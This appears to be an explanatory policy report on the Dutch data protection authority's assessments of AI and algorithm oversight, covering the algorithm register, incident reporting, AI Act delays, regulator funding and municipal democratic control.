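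The AP's best example of harm from many algorithms reacting in the same way is algorithmic trading, which has already caused damage. On 10 October 2025, after news about trade relations between the United States and China, about 7 billion dollars in cryptocurrency value disappeared within 40 minutes, 3.2 billion of it in the first minute. Many trading algorithms reacted to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further and set off more selling. The AP compares this with the crash on the New York stock market on 6 May 2010, which ended when the exchange paused trading. In both cases, each algorithm may have done what its owner wanted, but so many sold at once that prices crashed.

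In cybersecurity, organisations depend on the same cloud platforms and software, so an attack on one supplier can reach a company whose own security is good. AI can help attackers find weaknesses faster and exploit many of them at once. For AI agents, the AP describes a scenario in which several agents manage cloud computing and all respond to a disruption by moving resources. Their corrections reinforce one another, and services fail in several sectors before anyone can intervene. The AP says such scenarios are "not hypothetical", but the only support it gives for the one about agents is fast technical progress, and it cites no case in which this had happened.

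The AP recommends stress tests because inspecting each system separately would miss this kind of failure. In a stress test, operators simulate a shock, such as the loss of a large AI provider, and trace how it spreads between systems. They can then add a backup, an emergency stop or a human decision at the points where the chain reaction starts. The idea comes from banking, where years of work by banks, legislators and regulators have made the system more stable. Banking supervisors can demand the data they need for such a test, but the AP complains that it lacks a full view of which organisations use which AI systems. Without that, nobody can simulate how a failure would spread between those systems.

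## Do the reports find oversight adequate, and how has the government responded?

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) finds oversight inadequate, and its assessment has hardly changed since 2023. In edition 2, it cautiously estimated that the risks of algorithms and AI had grown over the past year and that control was not keeping up. In edition 6, it wrote that organisations were introducing AI so fast that control and supervision had too little room to develop. The government has mostly agreed with the AP about the problems, but has been slower to accept remedies that would bind its own ministries or cost money.

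### The master plan

In edition 2, the AP proposed a national master plan for algorithms and AI. It took the idea from the Delta plan, the flood defences that the Netherlands built after the disaster of 1953. The plan had five elements, each with a goal for 2030:

- human control, so that people know enough to use AI safely and have protection against its risks
- secure applications and systems
- organisations that are fully in control of the algorithms they use
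- a national ecosystem and infrastructure
- international standards and cooperation

The AP also proposed judging progress on the safety of systems by a rising number of registered systems and a falling number of reported incidents. The number of reported incidents is a poor indicator because, as the AP wrote in the same edition, few incidents ever reach a regulator. If reporting improved, the number would rise even if the systems became safer.

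In February 2025 the AP was still asking for a "Nationaal Deltaplan AI". The government's own plan is its digitalisation strategy of July 2025, which includes AI as one of its pillars and aims for wider use of AI in government. In edition 6, the AP complained that other aims in the strategy risked overshadowing responsible use. It also said the strategy lacked attention to people who benefit less from digitalisation, such as older people and those on lower incomes.

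### Algorithms missing from the register

The algorithm register held about 190 algorithms in November 2023 and 700 in February 2025. Government bodies had marked only 25 of those 700 as high-risk AI systems, according to *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI* by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP thought this was partly because these bodies were unsure which of their algorithms counted as AI under the AI Act.

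The best evidence of a gap in the register is the ministries' own inventory for the AI Act, which listed 370 algorithms. The register contained 199 algorithms from ministries and their agencies in July 2025 and 232 in November. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens took this comparison from Algorithm Audit. The difference of 138 may understate the gap, because the register also accepts simple algorithms that the AI Act does not cover, so some of the 232 may not be on the ministries' list.

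The AP also found that nearly 20% of the register entries that government bodies added or changed between June and December 2025 were for secure email or for removing names from documents. Only 15% concerned core municipal work in care and social services. Many municipalities had registered nothing. Some entries were better examples, such as the child protection board's entry for a system that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend.

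The AP's remedy is to make registration compulsory, and in edition 6 it asked for this to be included in the coalition agreement. The government had announced plans for such a duty in 2022, but its commitment has since weakened. In December 2023 senators from five parties sent questions about edition 1 and asked for a reply within four weeks. The government took four months. In its reply, published in the *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2024) of the Eerste Kamer (the Dutch Senate), it said it had begun to look at how the register could become compulsory. In August 2025 the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties wrote, in its response to edition 4, that it was exploring whether a compulsory register was desirable. According to the AP, the cabinet ended that exploration later in 2025 by listing what it was already doing without a legal duty.

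The government did accept a set of deadlines. Ministries and their agencies agreed to register all high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and ministries sent parliament their plans for other algorithms with a large impact. The counts for November suggest they were well behind.

The government waited mainly because the AI Act will require providers to enter high-risk systems in an EU database. In 2024 it made sense to avoid two overlapping registration duties. But the EU database will not cover simple algorithms, which the government itself told the senators can also endanger fundamental rights. A Dutch duty could be limited to simple algorithms.

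The senators also asked whether anyone used the register. A survey had found that 9% of the population knew of it, and the website had 400 to 500 visitors a week. The government did not want a publicity campaign yet, because people might look for an algorithm that affected them and not find it. That is a fair reason, but it makes public awareness depend on the ministries and municipalities that are slow to register their algorithms.

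Senators from GroenLinks-PvdA wanted every government decision to mention any algorithm that played a part in it, as they said decisions in France already did. The government had just opened a public consultation on the subject. The AP reports that the consultation ended in 2025 with a statement that transparency matters, but set out no concrete next step.

### Incidents that stay hidden

For edition 2, the AP surveyed 24 Dutch regulators. More than 40% had investigated the use or effects of algorithms in 2023, but only a few had received complaints or other signals from the public about incidents. The AP said there were few complaints because people do not know when an algorithm is involved and organisations do not have to report incidents. Regulators therefore depend largely on what they find themselves. The consumer authority, for example, took action against web shops with countdown timers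 after finding that the offers continued when the time was up.

The AP also cited an OECD count of AI incidents in the world's news, which had risen about tenfold in a year. This count is weak evidence about the Netherlands, and much of the rise may reflect the attention AI received after ChatGPT came out. In edition 6, the AP reported that incidents and risks had become a slightly smaller share of AI news, and acknowledged that news coverage is an imperfect measure.

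In its reply to the senators, the government said the AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to monitor them and report incidents. It also noted that anyone can object to a government decision free of charge within six weeks, which helps people who already suspect that something went wrong. The government did not propose a Dutch reporting duty for the years before the European one takes effect.

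After testing companion apps for edition 4, the AP also asked for more research into chatbots as therapists. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations answered that no research specifically on therapeutic use was under way. It mentioned a group of hospitals and other care institutions that was validating language models for use in care, and the upcoming requirement to label AI-generated content. Neither will show whether people in distress are better or worse off after talking to a chatbot.

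### Missing standards and a later deadline

Technical standards turn the AI Act's broad requirements for high-risk systems into steps that a company can follow and an auditor can check. About ten European standards should eventually support the Act, but when the AP wrote edition 6, only one, on quality management, was far enough along to go to consultation in the autumn of 2026. Organisations told the AP they were also unsure about basics such as how to classify their systems and what to document.

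In edition 4, the AP advised the government to build the standards into the Algoritmekader, its guide to the rules for algorithms in government. The ministry accepted this and added that it wanted shared norms for government AI that auditors could check. The recommendation was easy to accept because European standards bodies are still writing the standards, so there is little to build in yet.

The delay contributed to a postponement of the law itself. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for uses such as recruitment were originally due to apply from August 2026. Computable reported in August 2026 that, from December 2027, certain organisations would have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices,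 the Commission proposed moving the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

Other parts of the Act went ahead. On 2 August 2026, the Commission began to enforce it and new transparency duties took effect (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*).

The AP had argued against a pause. It feared that companies would feel less urgency to bring their systems under control, and that uncertainty would also slow the use of AI. The first fear is plausible, since the AP already saw a risk that providers would wait and see. But its own findings on standards also support postponement. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess how accurate its system needed to be, and regulators would have had no standard for judging that guess.

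### Regulators without a mandate or a budget

In November 2024, the AP and the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, advised the government on who should supervise the AI Act. They recommended that existing regulators supervise AI in the products and sectors they already know, with the AP and the RDI coordinating centrally. The health inspectorate would supervise AI in medical devices, for example, and the financial regulators AI in finance. This fits the DCA's founding principle that knowledge of a sector matters. The AP would supervise most of the high-risk uses that had no product regulator yet, such as recruitment, so the advice would give a large share of the new work to one of the two bodies that wrote it.

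EU countries had to designate their regulators by August 2025. That month, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations wrote that the cabinet was still preparing supervision and the act needed to establish it. The ministry promised parliament more information in the autumn and said regulators would work out the costs once the text of the act was available.

In edition 6, the AP wrote that without the act and the money, regulators could not build up staff or do enough to explain the rules. They also could not open the "sandbox", a scheme in which regulators help companies while they develop a system. The AP had no funding for its preparations in 2026 or for supervision in later years, and expected an answer only in the second quarter. It thought it unwise to invest in an AI factory without also investing in the supervision of what it produces.

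The government put a draft implementation act out to consultation on 20 April 2026, more than eight months after the deadline. In September, the AP had yet to take on its new role, according to Monterie (2026) in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. He described the role as a heavy extra task, a main part of which is preventing banned AI practices. He also included coordinating algorithm supervision in this task, although the AP has done that since 2023.

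The government has been less willing to widen the AP's powers outside the AI Act. In 2023 senators from D66 pointed out that the AP was judging risks to all fundamental rights while its powers covered only personal data. The government answered that the AP was sufficiently equipped, because many high-impact algorithms use personal data and more than twenty other regulators have powers of their own. That answer does not address algorithms that use no personal data and fall under no other regulator. When senators from Volt asked which sectors lacked a regulator, the government passed the question to the AP.

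In the same reply, the government told the senators that the DCA had received extra money partly to audit algorithms. This is puzzling, because auditing is not among the DCA's three tasks and the DCA has no power to demand access to a system. A senator who relied on this answer would have thought supervision was stronger than it was.

### Can elected councils keep control?

Municipalities make many of the decisions about algorithms. For edition 3, in the summer of 2024, the AP studied whether municipal councils could keep control of these decisions. It surveyed 85 municipal organisations and 35 local audit offices, and also examined what hindered councillors.

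The AP started from a simple model. The council sets limits on the use of algorithms, and the municipal organisation stays within them and is open about what it does. Audit offices, ombudsmen and the press investigate independently and report to the council or the public, so the council can adjust the limits.

The study found weaknesses at every step. Many municipalities estimated that they used only a few algorithms but were unsure of the number. Officials had tended to see algorithms as a way to work efficiently rather than as a political choice, and they shared too little information with councils. Councillors cited a lack of knowledge and said the subject got too little priority. Fewer than one in ten of the 35 audit offices, or at most three, had investigated algorithms in the previous five years. More than half considered themselves competent to do so, but many could afford only one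 or two investigations a year on any subject.

The 85 organisations correspond to at most a quarter of the country's 342 municipalities. Those that answered a survey about algorithms are probably more interested in them than those that did not, so the overall situation may be worse. The municipalities gave only an estimate of their number of algorithms, but their uncertainty matters because a council cannot supervise systems that its officials cannot list.

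In its paper for the Senate of February 2025, the AP drew six conditions for democratic control from this work:

- administrators and officials who understand algorithms and keep a grip on them
- enough staff for human control of AI systems
- funding for outside checks by audit offices and ombudsmen
- openness about the use of algorithms towards everyone involved in control
- time for scrutiny, including in committees on digital affairs
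- access to independent expertise for elected representatives

Each condition requires a "sufficient" amount of something, but the AP does not say how much that is. Its call for compulsory audits of risky algorithms is more specific, and would include algorithms that do not meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The AP also warned that complying with the Act is not the same as democratic control, because the Act does not regulate when governments must involve elected representatives or what they must tell them.

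The government has done the most about the first of the six conditions. In its response to edition 4, it agreed that civil servants need to understand AI and referred to courses at its academy for digital government, but these courses do not help a local audit office that lacks the money for a third investigation.

### The AP's capacity and its interest in the answer

The AP has a stake in its recommendations as well as its ratings, since it asks for faster powers and more money for regulators. *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Zouridis, Leenes et al., 2024), which evaluates the AP's work from 2018 to 2023, gives some idea of whether more money would help. The researchers, from Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot, analysed documents and held about thirty interviews inside and outside the AP. The AP commissioned the evaluation through an independent committee.

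The evaluation does not assess how well the DCA works, because the researchers lacked the time and budget to cover the coordination of algorithm supervision or the AI Act. They did see the coordinating role as part of a shift in the AP's mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world, and found that the AP did not yet have the capacity to fulfil that mission. They warned that the AP's core task, enforcing the GDPR, could become a lower priority.

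This finding supports the AP's claim that it is short of capacity, but the AP could also close the gap between its promises and its capacity by promising less. The researchers noted that the AP can count complaints, fines and finished investigations but cannot measure how much they protect people. Without such a measure, nobody can say how much another ten million euros would improve that protection.

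Zouridis and colleagues also found that the AP seemed to place itself above other regulators, and that better cooperation would make supervision more effective. The criticism concerns the AP as a whole, but it matters for the DCA because the DCA depends on the goodwill of those regulators.

The AP has asked for more money, but its budget is being cut. It will receive 56.8 million euros in 2027, 3.1 million less than in 2026, Monterie reported from the budget papers. A year earlier, the government had planned a cut 3.8 million larger. Deeper cuts follow, and in 2030 the AP will have 49.4 million, about 18% less than in 2026 before accounting for inflation. The AP says it needs 100 million. The director of the consumers' association Consumentenbond called the cuts incomprehensible at a time of more data leaks and the rise of AI.

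These totals cover the whole AP and do not show whether the DCA loses money. The 3.6 million a year planned for the unit from 2026 is about 6% of the AP's 2027 budget. The AP could afford to spare the unit, but the whole cut would then fall on the rest of the organisation, including the staff who handle privacy complaints and already struggle to do so on time.

Outside evidence supports the AP's account of the gaps in oversight more than its estimate of what closing them would cost. In 2024 the Court of Audit, which gains nothing from a larger AP, counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations. Only about 5% of the systems were in the algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, whose research the AP cites in edition 6, found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess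 or limit its risks systematically. None of its respondents in education mentioned that AI could affect the right to education.

Both findings point to weak control inside organisations. They do not establish that the AP needs 100 million euros, or that the AP rather than another regulator should do the work. The case for compulsory registration is stronger, because it rests on counts made by others and registration would bring the AP no money. The government, which has put registration off, also has an interest in the outcome, because its own ministries would have to comply.
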